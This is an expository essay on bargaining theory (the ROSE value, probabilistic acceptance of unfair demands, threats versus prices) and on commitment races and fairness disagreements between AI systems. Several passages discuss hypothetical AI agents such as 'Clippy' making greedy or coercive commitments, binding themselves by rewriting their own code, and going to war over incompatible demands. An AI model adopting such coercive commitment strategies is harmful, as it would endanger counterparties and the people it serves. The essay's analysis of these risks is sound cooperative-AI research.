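Suppose Alice moves first and commits to the beach, assuming that Bob will then do whatever earns him the most. He earns $50 in either place, so an extra cent is enough to send him to the airport. Alice gets $200 and Bob gets $50.

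If Bob moves first, he commits to the beach. Alice can then earn $100 in either place, so she will go to the airport for another cent, which leaves him $100. But she can do better by offering to take the beach herself, guaranteeing Bob his $100 if he goes to the airport, and keeping the other $150. Averaging the two games gives Alice $175 and Bob $75.

The formula for two players follows the same steps. Let T be the largest total they could earn. For each strategy that player 1 could commit to, take the largest total still possible and subtract the most that player 2 could earn alone in response. Let S₁ be the largest of these differences, and let S₂ be the same quantity with the roles reversed. Then

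player 1 gets T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2

and player 2 gets the rest of T. Here T is 250, Alice's S is 200 and Bob's is 100.

Bob's device no longer earns him anything. If he moves first and uses it, both the total and what Alice could earn alone fall by $100, so the difference between them stays the same. If he moves second, he gains nothing by using it. If he got one cent's worth of enjoyment from using it, his share would rise by about one cent.

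For games in which one player acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor proved that no other solution meets five conditions:

- Nobody gets less than they could guarantee themselves.
- The players don't waste any money.
- Duplicate options make no difference.
- The player who acts never loses by having more options.
- The power to destroy the other's payoff at no cost makes no difference.

For games in which both players act, he had no comparable proof that satisfied him.

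The ROSE value is closely related to denying the other party more than its fair share. Suppose each seller treats the game in which they move first as the fair one. Alice thinks Bob deserves $50, and Bob thinks Alice deserves $150. If each refuses to let the other have more than that, as under Armstrong's rule, Alice gets $150, Bob gets $50, and they waste the remaining $50. Splitting that $50 equally gives Alice $175 and Bob $75, which is the ROSE value.

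If the sellers could choose their own claims, that last step would lead both to exaggerate, because each extra dollar claimed would bring in 50 cents. The ROSE value avoids this only because the payoffs in the game fix the claims. It could therefore supply the fair share for an acceptance rule, but the rule would still be needed to make unfair demands unprofitable.

The ROSE value also gives the disagreement point a smaller role. Suppose the two parties can only divide the $10, and disagreement would cost the responder an extra $10. Nash's solution then gives the demander everything. The ROSE value still gives each party $5, however bad disagreement becomes, because either could already have asked for the whole $10. The disagreement point matters only when it limits what a party can ask for. If the responder could get $4 elsewhere, the demander could ask for at most $6 and the responder for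 the full $10, so the ROSE value would give the responder $7. Ray and Vohra treat threats by groups similarly. They use what a group could get by leaving to limit the possible outcomes, but they don't subtract it from anybody's payoff.

### Several answers in one game

When the parties can't pay each other in money, calculating the ROSE value requires an exchange rate between their utilities. The rate is the slope of the Pareto frontier at the outcome being tested, and several outcomes in one game can pass the test, each at its own rate. Each is at least as good for both parties as a coin toss that gives the winner their favorite outcome among those the loser wouldn't walk away from.

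Diffractor suggested that the parties bargain again over which of these outcomes to choose. Each round should leave less to fight over, so they could stop after a few rounds and lose little, although he hadn't proved that this works. One reader objected that a stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything to win the small amount left in dispute.

### Threats that look like prices

Conditional threats are a more serious problem. Suppose the responder has $10 and can keep it or hand it over to a robber. If the robber can do nothing to her, he gets nothing under the ROSE value. He also gets nothing if he has a device that destroys $10 of hers whatever she does. But if the device destroys the money only when she refuses to hand it over, he gets $5, which is the average of what he gets when he moves first and when she does. When he moves first, she ends up with nothing whether or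 not she hands over the money, so he can take all $10. When she moves first, he gets nothing.

A threat of $1,000 would bring him the same $5, so he has no reason to make a larger threat than necessary. Under the CoCo value, a larger threat could have earned him more. But the robbery still earns him $5, and Diffractor described his solution as resistant to threats, not immune to them.

It is hard to rule out conditional threats without also ruling out ordinary trade. In an example from a reader, Bob is a baker with a loaf that he can give to Alice or throw away. Suppose the loaf is worth $4 to her and, now that he has baked it, nothing to him, so the ROSE value has her pay him a cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way.

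Bob would do better if he could commit to throwing the loaf away unless she paid $4. The ROSE value would then give him $2, half of what the loaf is worth to her, which looks like a reasonable price. But his commitment has the same form as the robber's threat, because each of them will destroy something the other party wants unless he is paid.

The difference is that the loaf belongs to Bob and the $10 belongs to the responder, and a table of payoffs doesn't show who owns what. Without that information, self-defense looks like extortion. An owner who guards her gold is also making a conditional threat, since she makes stealing it worse for the thief than leaving it alone, and one reader thought it would be absurd for a thief to hold out against that threat. Or suppose a man offers a merchant safe passage through a desert in return for some of his silk. He is extorting the merchant if he commands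 the bandits, but selling a service if he only knows how to keep them away. The merchant faces the same choice in both cases, so he can't decide whether the price is fair until he knows why the bandits are there.

### Costs and effort that came first

Even when ownership is clear, the parties may disagree about the point from which to measure the surplus. Suppose Bob's ingredients cost him $1. If he and Alice negotiate before he bakes, the loaf will create $3 of surplus, and an equal split sets the price at $2.50. If they negotiate afterwards, he can't recover the dollar, so the surplus is $4 and an equal split sets the price at $2. Economists call the risk that a buyer will wait until the costs are sunk the hold-up problem. If Alice thinks $2 is fair and Bob asks for $2.50, the acceptance rule limits her to accepting 80% of the time, even though they might have agreed on $2.50 before he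 baked.

Before Bob bakes the bread, the ROSE value sets the price at $1.01, which covers his costs and leaves him a profit of one cent. If there is only a 50% chance that Alice will want bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 when she does, which covers his costs on average.

The children in *planecrash* face the same question when they divide jellychips. Two of them must solve a puzzle together before a machine releases 12 chips, and sometimes the puzzle is much harder for one than for the other. One child proposes that they each rate their own effort from 0 to 12 and divide the chips in that ratio. A reader compared this with the Shapley value for a case where one child's work is equivalent to losing three chips and the other's to losing one.

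| Standard | Harder worker gets | Other child gets | Gains after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore effort | 6 | 6 | 3 and 5 |
| Repay effort, then split equally | 7 | 5 | 4 and 4 |
| Divide in proportion to effort | 9 | 3 | 6 and 2 |

The reader preferred the Shapley division, seven and five, because the pair created a net gain of eight chips and neither could have created any of it alone. This division is equal when measured from before the work, while six each is equal when measured from after it, and nine and three treats the chips as wages. If the harder worker demands nine and the other child thinks seven is fair, the acceptance rule lets the second child accept at most seven times in nine.

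Ignoring effort has the practical advantage that neither child can get more chips by overstating how hard the puzzle was, as they could under either of the other standards. The extra work may also even out between children who play together often. But neither advantage compensates a child who did most of the work in the only round they played.

### Whether incentives can pick one standard

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* left the choice of the fair outcome to a "magical" method, but Yudkowsky hoped that incentives would push agents towards a common one. He concluded that everyone has an incentive to follow what he called the "Galactic Schelling Point", because greedier standards waste more of the surplus and looser ones invite exploitation. A *Schelling point* is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose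 it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station.

The argument gives agents a reason to stick to a standard they already share, but it works equally well for almost any standard. Imagine a community where everyone believes that the demander should get $7 of the $10. Under the acceptance rule, a demander who asks for $8 gets less than $7 on average, and one who asks for $5 gets $5. If one responder decides that $5 each is fair, she accepts demands for $7 at most 71% of the time. As long as demanders keep asking for $7, she gets at most about $2.14 on average, while her neighbors get $3. Nobody gains by dissenting alone, and the same would be true if everyone believed that the demander should get $9.

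Something besides these incentives has to make one standard more prominent than the others. Symmetry can do this for an even split of $10 between strangers, since neither has a reason to expect the larger share. It helps much less with the baker, the two children or the hot-dog sellers, whose positions differ. Kalai and Kalai offer the CoCo value as a natural focal point because games with binding contracts have so many equilibria that theorists need a way to choose among them. But the CoCo value gives Alice $150 and the ROSE value gives her $175, and it is hard to see why two strangers would independently expect each other to pick the same one.

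In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved because they let members of a group settle on one of many possible equilibria without fighting. He holds that each society's history shapes how its members weigh one person's gains against another's, so no standard has to be correct for agents everywhere. Some experimental evidence fits this view. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half, which would be strange if everyone only wanted as large a share as possible.

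Binmore's account explains how neighbors can agree, but it explains less about how two parties can agree when their communities have different stable standards. *Cooperative Oracles* takes such differences as given, assigning each player its own fair set without explaining where the set came from. Julian Stastny and colleagues, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), argue that the disagreement itself can prevent cooperation. They studied learning algorithms in games with several efficient outcomes that favor different players, and found that algorithms designed to cooperate often failed when the players followed different norms. Agents that could switch to another norm cooperated more often, but some failures remained because an agent that will accept many norms is easier to exploit.

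The incentives Yudkowsky describes therefore seem to stabilize whichever standard a group already shares, but they don't pick one for agents who don't share one. A responder can still choose her own standard carefully, by refusing to count harms that the demander created as bargaining leverage and by settling the starting point before anyone has spent money or effort. For example, if Alice and Bob agree on a price over the phone, they don't have to argue about the ingredients afterwards.

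## How much value is lost when fairness standards differ

When two parties follow different standards of fairness, the shares they claim can add up to more than the surplus. The responder then refuses some deals that would have left both of them better off. The value lost depends on how far the combined claims exceed the surplus, and on whether the demander insists on his claim or adjusts it to what he expects her to accept.

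### The loss from one pair of claims

Let the surplus be 1, and suppose the demander claims a and the responder claims b, where a + b is greater than 1. She thinks he deserves 1 − b, so the limit on her acceptance probability is (1 − b)/a. They get the whole surplus if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, so their expected loss is the probability that she refuses:

1 − (1 − b)/a = (a + b − 1)/a

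If he claims $6 of the $10 and she claims $5, the loss is 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%. A small margin, using the exponent of 1.01, raises the loss only to 16.8%.

If she refused every offer below $5 and he still asked for $6, they would lose everything. Under Armstrong's rule, which gives each party what the other thinks it deserves, he gets $5 and she gets $4, so they lose only $1, or 10%. In general, if the parties claim shares a and b of the total, Armstrong's rule loses a + b − 1, the overlap between their claims.

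The lottery's average loss is that overlap divided by a, so it exceeds Armstrong's loss whenever the demander claims less than the whole surplus. The extra loss is the responder's own share of the deals she refuses. With claims of $6 and $5, she loses her $4 one time in six, or 67 cents on average. This is the difference between Armstrong's loss of $1 and the lottery's average loss of $1.67.

| Demander claims | Responder claims | Lottery loses | Armstrong's rule loses | Flat refusal loses |
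|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.01 | $5 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 100% |
| $5.50 | $5 | 9.1% | 5% | 100% |
| $6 | $5 | 16.7% | 10% | 100% |
| $5 | $6 | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| $6 | $6 | 33.3% | 20% | 100% |
| $9 | $5 | 44.4% | 40% | 100% |

With the overlap fixed at $1, the lottery loses more value if the responder has the larger claim. She has to refuse one time in five to lower the demander's average payoff by $1 if he asks for $5, but only one time in six if he asks for $6. The lottery comes close to Armstrong's rule when he asks for $9, because each refusal then costs her only $1.

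Stepping down from the fair point can lose more or less than the lottery. If both parties use the penalty s, each ends up s(a + b − 1)/(1 − s) below what the other thinks they deserve. Adding both shortfalls to the overlap gives a total loss of

(a + b − 1)(1 + s)/(1 − s)

For claims of $6 and $5, stepping down wastes 12.2% of the value when the penalty s is 1/10 and 30% when s is 1/2, as in Yudkowsky's example. The lottery wastes less than stepping down when s is above 1/4.

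If the parties would get something even without a deal, the formulas apply to their gains over the disagreement point. In the four-round game from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the 80% lottery loses 20% of the eight points that Alice and Bob could gain together. Armstrong's rule, which would give them 11 and 12 points, loses 12.5%.

The formulas also assume that when one party gains an extra dollar, the other loses exactly a dollar. If the other loses more, the total loss can be larger. *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player wants to cooperate only 90% of the time. Each claims only 10% more than it would get from full cooperation, but the other player would lose 20% if that claim were met. Armstrong's rule therefore loses 20% of the possible gain, and the penalty of 1/10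 raises the loss to 23%.

### The average loss when standards vary

Claims don't always overlap. If the demander thinks he deserves $4 and the responder thinks she deserves $5, he offers her $6 and she accepts. Suppose the two claims are independent and uniformly distributed between $4 and $6, and the demander always asks for exactly what he claims. Half of all pairs then have overlapping claims. The average loss across all pairs is 6.1% of the surplus under the lottery, 3.3% under Armstrong's rule, and 50% under flat refusal.

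If the claims instead range from $3 to $7, the lottery's average loss rises to 11.3%. If they range only from $4.90 to $5.10, it falls below 1%. Flat refusal loses 50% in each case, because it treats an overlap of one cent like an overlap of several dollars. Parties therefore gain much more by bringing their standards closer together under the acceptance rule than under flat refusal.

### When the demander adjusts his demand

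A demander who knows the responder's policy and only wants money asks for what the responder considers fair, whether she accepts unfair offers with a calculated probability or always refuses them. She accepts, and no value is lost, no matter how much more he thinks he deserves.

The losses above occur when the demander sincerely insists on his own standard. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024), a paper on ways to recover value from failed bargaining, describes the problem as each player using a strategy from a different efficient equilibrium. Either "$6 for him and $4 for her" or "$5 each" would use up the whole $10 surplus, but his demand for $6 and her claim to $5 add up to $11. A demander who has already committed to $6 causes the same loss even if he doesn't think it is fair.

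Part of the surplus can also be wasted when one bargainer is willing to adjust but doesn't know what the other considers fair, or when the other doesn't see clearly what the first has claimed. This can happen even when neither insists on a standard.

### Uncertainty about the responder's standard

Suppose the demander knows that responders use the acceptance rule, but doesn't know how much his responder considers fair for him to receive. This amount, f, is equally likely to be anything from $4 to $5. If responders accept exactly at the limit, a demand of d earns him d when d is no more than f. A larger demand is accepted with probability f/d, so it earns him f on average. For any given f, his expected earnings are therefore the smaller of d and f.

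This means asking for more never lowers his expected payoff. If the responder would allow him $4.20, he expects $4.20 whether he demands $4.20 or $5. If she would allow him $5, he gets the full $5 by demanding it. He therefore asks for at least $5. Since f averages $4.50, responders accept a demand for $5 about 90% of the time, and the parties lose 10% of the surplus. He expects the same $4.50 from any larger demand, although a demand for $9 would waste half the surplus.

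Now suppose responders accept with probability (f/d)² whenever d is larger than f. A demand for $5 from a responder who would allow $4.20 now earns only $3.53 on average, so asking for too much costs him 67 cents. To find his best demand, measure d and f as shares of the surplus and average over all values of f from 0.4 to 0.5. For a demand in that range, he expects

5d − 20d²/3 − 16/(75d)

This is highest when d is about 0.453, so he asks for $4.53. Responders accept that demand about 94% of the time, and the loss falls from 10% to 6%.

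The steeper rule destroys less value because it changes what the proposer asks for. Responders would refuse a demand for $5 almost twice as often as before, so he no longer makes it. His expected payoff falls from $4.50 to $4.26, while the responders' average payoff rises from $4.50 to $5.14.

The exponent of 1.01 is far too small to have this effect. It gives a demander who knows her standard a reason to ask for no more than his fair share, but a demander with this uncertainty would still ask for $4.99.

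But a steeper rule wastes more value when a demander won't adjust. This table compares a demander who maximizes his expected money with one who sincerely insists on $5, when both face the same responders.

| Probability of accepting a demand above f | Adjusting demander asks for | Loss with adjusting demander | Loss with demander who insists on $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f/d | $5.00 | 10% | 10% |
| (f/d)² | $4.53 | 6% | 19% |
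| (f/d)⁵ | $4.22 | 3% | 39% |
| Zero | $4.00 | 0% | 100% |

Which rule wastes less therefore depends on how many demanders insist. In this example, squaring the fraction reduces the total loss if fewer than about a third insist. Responders who care only about their own money gain from squaring it unless about 60% or more of demanders insist, because demanders who adjust offer them more. Choosing the size of the penalty in the step-down procedure involves the same trade-off.

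Flat refusal looks good against the adjusting demander only because the range of f is narrow, so he prefers a certain $4 to risking refusal by asking for a little more. If f could range from $1 to $5, he would ask for $2.50, and 37.5% of responders would refuse. The plain f/d rule would lose 40% of the value, so neither rule works well when he knows so little about f.

Breakdowns are about as common in at least one real market. Freyberger and Larsen (2023), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, found that 35% of back-and-forth negotiations over the median product on eBay ended without a deal. Their analysis considers uncertainty about how much each side values the product, not about what each considers fair. The share of failed negotiations may also overstate the value lost, since deals with little to gain are more likely to fail.

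The demander's beliefs matter as much as the responder's policy. If he wrongly believed that every responder would allow him $5, he would ask for $5, and the squared rule would lose 19% instead of 6%. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* raises this issue for AI systems built by different developers, arguing that an agent can't be judged safe in isolation because its behavior depends on the other agents' notions of fairness and on how they form beliefs about their counterparts.

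### Responders who accept too often

Even a demander who knows the standard exactly may not know how firmly a particular responder will apply it. Yudkowsky uses the word *doves* for responders who accept low offers with high probability. If everyone else accepts an offer of $3 with a probability of 70%, a demander who makes that offer expects 0.7 × $7 = $4.90 from them, which is less than the $5 he could get by offering half. But if doves accept it 90% of the time, he expects $6.30 from them. When a fraction w of responders are doves and he can't tell who they are, offering $3 pays if

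4.90(1 − w) + 6.30w > 5

This is true when w is more than 1/14, or about 7%.

Responders lose much more than the proposer gains from an unfair offer. If 10% of responders are doves, he expects $5.04 from offering $3, four cents more than from an even split. Responders refuse the offer 28% of the time, which destroys an average of $2.80 of the $10. Their average payoff falls from $5 to $2.16.

The other responders can remove his profit by refusing more often. If a quarter of the population are doves, the others can accept a $3 offer at most 65% of the time. If half are doves, the limit is 53%. Once more than about 79% are doves, he profits even if the others refuse every time.

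This gives responders another reason to use a steeper rule than the calculation for a single pair requires. However, one responder in a large population has little effect on what demanders expect from a stranger. If she refuses more often, she bears the full loss from her extra refusals, while most of the benefit goes to other responders. She gains much only if demanders can recognize her, in which case the doves don't matter, or if her decision reflects what many similar responders will do.

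### Claims that the responder can't see clearly

In the standard ultimatum game, the responder sees exactly how much the demander claims. But a regulator deciding whether to shut down a factory can only estimate how much it will pollute. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, analyzes an ultimatum game in which the responder sees a noisy signal of the claim before accepting or refusing. The demander can claim more than the entire surplus, in which case accepting would leave the responder worse off than refusing.

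Both players know each other's preferences, yet the responder has to refuse some of the time. If she always accepted, the proposer would claim more than the whole surplus. If she knew that his claim left her something, she would accept whatever the signal showed, and he would again claim more. In every equilibrium where they sometimes agree, he therefore claims exactly the whole surplus, which leaves her equally well off whether she accepts or refuses. In the equilibrium with the most agreement, she refuses whenever the signal is above a cut-off just strict enough to stop him from claiming more.

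More noise leads to more refusals. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1 on a surplus of $10, Wolitzky's equation gives agreement about 95% of the time. Agreement falls to 70% with a standard deviation of $5 and to 38% with $10. (The paper gives the 70% figure for a variance of 0.5, but the equation produces it at a standard deviation of 0.5, which is $5 here.) Telling the other player how much he has claimed doesn't help the demander, because he would say the claim was small whatever it was.

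The responder gets nothing in this equilibrium because she decides after seeing the signal. If she could commit to a cut-off in advance, she could use the same method to hold him to a fair share. Suppose the standard deviation is $1 and she wants $5 to be his best claim. She has to accept whenever the claim appears to be about $6.27 or less and refuse otherwise. He then claims $5, but she refuses about 10% of the time because the claim looks too large. Each of them expects about $4.49. They lose about 10% of the surplus to measurement error, even though he claims only what they both consider fair.

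She also has to carry out refusals she knows are probably mistakes. Wolitzky finds that repeated dealings can replace a formal commitment if both sides see the signal. If she then accepts despite a bad signal, the demander knows it, and this can set off permanent conflict. If only she sees the signal, repeated dealings can't replace the commitment for a large class of strategies, because she does better by accepting any claim that leaves her something. The employee who rolled a die in private before a performance review had a similar problem, since the boss couldn't check the result.

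Wolitzky also considers a version in which one refusal starts a permanent conflict. Even if the risk in each round is small, the probability that conflict has begun eventually approaches 100%. At a constant risk of 5% per round, for example, it passes 50% in the 14th round.

### Projects that need several agreements

Losses also accumulate when one project needs several people to agree. Suppose each person accepts with a probability of 5/6, as a responder would for a $6 demand, and one refusal ends the project. The project goes ahead 58% of the time if it needs three agreements, 40% if it needs five and 16% if it needs ten. Ten separate deals with the same acceptance rate would lose only 16.7% of their total value on average, because one refusal wouldn't affect the other nine. Small disagreements cause little loss even in a joint project. If each of ten responders faces a demand for $5.01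 and refuses one time in 500, the project still goes ahead 98% of the time.

When several responders face the same demander, they can easily refuse more often than they need to. Suppose a developer needs land from three owners for a project that would create a surplus of $40. The owners think a fair split is $10 for each of the four parties, but the developer demands $13 and offers each owner $9. To make the higher demand unprofitable, the owners have to keep the probability that the whole project goes ahead just below 10/13, or about 77%. If they decide together with one shared random draw, about 23% of the surplus is lost on average.

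If each owner instead makes her own draw and accepts with probability 10/13, all three accept only 46% of the time. The loss rises to 54%. The developer's expected payoff is $5.92, although anything below $10 would have deterred him. Each owner's expected payoff falls from $6.92 with a shared draw to $4.10.

The owners can avoid most of this waste without coordinating their draws. Each can count only the extra dollar that the developer wants from her and accept with probability 10/11. All three then accept about 75% of the time, and the developer expects $9.77. The loss is 25%, two percentage points more than with a shared draw. Armstrong's rule would give the developer $10 and each owner $9, losing $3 of the $40, or 7.5%.

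## Whether demanders will adapt to the policy

The acceptance rule wastes nothing when the demander asks only for what the responder considers fair. He has a reason to do so only if he both believes she will refuse larger demands as often as the rule requires and takes her policy into account when choosing his demand. Writers on LessWrong have argued about the second condition since at least 2019, mostly with future AI systems in mind.

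### Making refusal credible

Suppose the demander asks for $6 and the responder's random draw comes up "refuse". Sticking to the rule now costs her the $4 she could have taken. A demander who expects her to take the money has no reason to ask for only $5.

A reputation can give her a reason to follow the rule if she will meet other demanders who know how she behaved, and if the reputation is worth more than $4 to her. But demanders, like threateners, need a long record to recognize a calculated probability. They would have to watch about 2,000 offers of $4 to tell an acceptance rate of 83% from one of 85%, which would make demanding $6 profitable. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggested that people who can't roll dice in public could publish statistics on their past responses. That might work for a large company, but not for someone selling one car.

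She could instead make a binding commitment, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. For example, she could agree to forfeit $5 if she accepts an offer after the draw has come up "refuse". The forfeit has to exceed what she would gain by accepting, which is $1 if he demands $9 but $4.99 if he demands $5.01, so the mildest unfair demands require the largest forfeit. Someone trustworthy also has to run the draw, and the demander has to learn about the arrangement before he makes his demand. If he refuses to look, the commitment can't influence him, just as a driver in Chicken gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel if the other driver is wearing a blindfold.

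If both parties are programs, readable source code can replace the contract. In an example by the economist Preston McAfee, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. Two players who submit this program both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. This is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs that can read each other's code. Changing one character in either program would end the cooperation, so later programs, including the one by LaVictoire and colleagues, search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. An agent doesn't need an unusual decision theory to use such a program, because even a strict causal reasoner can see that submitting it will affect what the other program does.

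A responder could submit the acceptance rule as a program if the demander can verify that the code he reads is the code that will run. But readable code doesn't determine whose terms the players adopt. One player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could submit a program that accepts only a biased lottery, leaving the other player barely better off than if both had betrayed. If the other player's best response is to accept, this is also an equilibrium.

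An updateless responder refuses unfair offers without outside enforcement, because refusing is part of the best policy. However, the demander has to be able to tell that she reasons this way. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, doubts that this would be easy. In most situations, agents do well by using everything they know, so a demander may expect her to do the same once she sees his offer.

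Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), questioned whether carrying out the refusal would be rational. He imagined a man enslaved on a desert island by someone who threatens to blow them both up. The slave changes his character so that he visibly ignores all threats, and this frees him. Later, the other man briefly forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it then. An updateless agent would consider the refusal rational too, but the disposition can protect either agent only while the threatener remembers it.

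### DiGiovanni's argument against the "Fair Policy"

In 2023, DiGiovanni called the proposal to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are the "Fair Policy". He argued that even if all agents who wanted a symmetric division agreed on the same one, the policy would solve bargaining only if nearly every agent adopted it or the others chose their best response to it.

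He doubted that nearly every agent would adopt it. If agents have to commit before they communicate, each would have to reason like the others and conclude that its own choice determines theirs. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model a situation, what evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. Experience may not make their approaches converge either, since the best way to bargain depends on the opponents. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will learn different lessons from one that has mostly met stubborn opponents. Agents may also become powerful enough for high-stakes negotiations before they are very good at negotiating.

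The doubt about whether demanders will best-respond to the policy comes from the reasoning behind the rule. The responder doesn't let the demander's commitment determine her policy, because he could exploit her if she did. He can reason the same way about her. If many responders will give in to a demand that clearly won't change, he may do better by fixing his demand at $9 without looking at her policy.

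Another critic pointed out that the demander could use the responder's method against her, punishing her according to how far her fair point is from his, so that her best response would be to adopt his standard. Each would then be trying to shape the other's incentives, and neither would succeed unless the other was willing to respond to them. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward each other for trying to be more sophisticated, and that he would refuse every offer below $9 from an opponent who played that way. The critic replied that this would hurt the opponent but also cost Yudkowsky the $1 on offer.

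A commenter on Samin's post made a similar argument about threats. The target wants a policy that doesn't depend on the threatener's, so that the threatener will adapt to it, and the threatener wants the same kind of policy so that the target will adapt. The commenter thought some differences between them might favor targets, who can cooperate with each other, but other differences might favor threateners.

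DiGiovanni doesn't expect greedy demands to be normal. Fair demands are safer because more kinds of agents accept them, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But an agent with unusual values might still choose to risk a greedy demand, especially if it would lose little in a fight.

### Why Clippy opts out

DiGiovanni applied the same argument to the step-down procedure, in which each party proposes deals that are increasingly bad for both until their lists meet. His example has two AI systems: Friendly, which has good values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use the procedure. Clippy opts out because agreeing to use it would assure Friendly that a disagreement can no longer lead to a costly fight, and Friendly might then demand more.

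Suppose Clippy and Friendly are dividing $10 and Clippy demands $7. Clippy believes that without the procedure, Friendly would settle for $3 with 90% probability and otherwise insist on $5, leaving both with nothing, so Clippy expects $6.30. If they use the procedure with a penalty of 1/10 and Friendly always claims $5, Clippy gets only $4.78. But if Friendly still settled for $3 with 90% probability, Clippy would expect about $6.78 and would want to take part.

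Friendly could therefore promise that Clippy's agreement to the procedure would not lead it to demand more. This promise is hard to verify, because Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Friendly had believed Clippy was opting out. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident that Friendly will back down, but he notes this needs a separate argument.

### Commitment races

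Daniel Kokotajlo described the more general danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He called an agent "consequentialist" if it looks only at the expected consequences of its actions and ignores how its options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to credible threats unless it cares enough about its reputation. Two of them will therefore race to commit first, as in Yudkowsky's precommitment warfare.

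An agent commits "first" if it does so before learning what the other will do, whether or not it acts earlier in time. This gives it an advantage if the other then learns of the commitment and adapts to it. Thinking longer would produce a wiser commitment, but it also increases the risk of discovering that the other has already committed. Both may therefore commit too early, without knowing what the other has done.

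In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up at war. The war comes from their commitment to heavy punishment, as the disagreement alone needn't be so destructive. In the earlier $100 example, the demander's shares under the two solutions differ by less than $5. If he insisted on the Nash solution and the responder applied the acceptance rule using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she would accept about 93% of the time.

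People rarely fight over incompatible commitments like these, but Kokotajlo doubted this would reassure us about AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves permanently by changing their own code. One of his friends, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to make the commitment binding.

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when an opponent seems committed. He would apply the acceptance rule to committed demanders too, so they couldn't avoid it by committing earlier. Samin likewise argues that the responder can see a commitment and still respond as she would have if the demander could change his mind.

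Both replies explain how the responder should treat a commitment. Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was less confident that the AI systems people actually build would. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, said he had been working on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and wasn't sure a good solution existed even in theory. Yudkowsky still had no formal solution either, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

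Updateless reasoning doesn't remove the problem when both sides use it. If each side protects its bargaining power by ignoring the other's commitment, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's choice. With the payoffs from Samin's version, a driver should go straight rather than swerve only if he is more than 95% sure that the other will swerve. Both drivers could be that confident and be wrong.

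### A proposed solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, argued that very intelligent agents don't need to rush to commit. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent only has to commit before it simulates the other party, and it can postpone the simulation until it has thought carefully. Each knows that the other will also commit before simulating, so both have a reason to choose demands that are likely to be compatible.

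If their demands overlap slightly, each destroys a little of the other's share, which gives the same result as the step-down procedure with a penalty of 1/2. For example, if each claims 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47% and they waste the remaining 6%.

Within days, the writer became less confident. On April 13, they added a note at the top of the post acknowledging that, before committing, an agent might accidentally imagine the other party accurately enough for that party's threats to affect it. They still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, they added a second note describing a potentially fatal flaw.

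The flaw involves an agent that behaves like a rock with an ultimatum painted on it, making a demand and never changing it, whatever the responder does. Suppose the responder refuses to give in to such agents, except those that committed before they could learn about this exception. She benefits from the exception, because she gets something from these agents and it can't have encouraged them to commit. But if responders generally make this exception, an agent that commits to an ultimatum without first learning how responders will react will profit, so agents will again race to commit first.

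A commenter had argued, much as Samin does about stones, that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. The writer thought this might be right even if the greedy agent couldn't simulate the responder, because the agent might still understand some simpler reasoning that the responder also uses. By then, the post claimed only that its procedure might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

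### The dispute in April 2026

On April 20, 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off. The agenda describes two AI systems that each create a successor committed to demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying commitments takes time, both systems may commit their successors before either discovers the conflict. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other's was incompatible, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

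Samin commented that smart agents using logical decision theory should be able to solve this without any special work on bargaining, and linked to his post. According to the reply, a demander who knows the responder's policy would indeed be making a mistake by threatening her, but a demander may have committed to his threat when he expected her to use a different policy. The threat then turns out badly for both, even though it seemed worthwhile to him when he made it.

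Samin's claim about timing doesn't answer this objection. The responder can ignore when Bob committed, but her response comes too late to change what he believed at the time. Her policy can prevent his threat only if he has an accurate idea of it beforehand.

### Economic models of incompatible commitments

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) builds on Schelling's account to model why rational people might make conflicting commitments. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to try to commit to a demand. Each then learns how much they would lose by backing down, which neither knew in advance, and decides whether to do so. Trying to commit can be worthwhile because the other side's commitment may turn out to be weaker. Sometimes both commitments hold, so the bargainers can fail to agree even though both are rational and know that a profitable deal exists.

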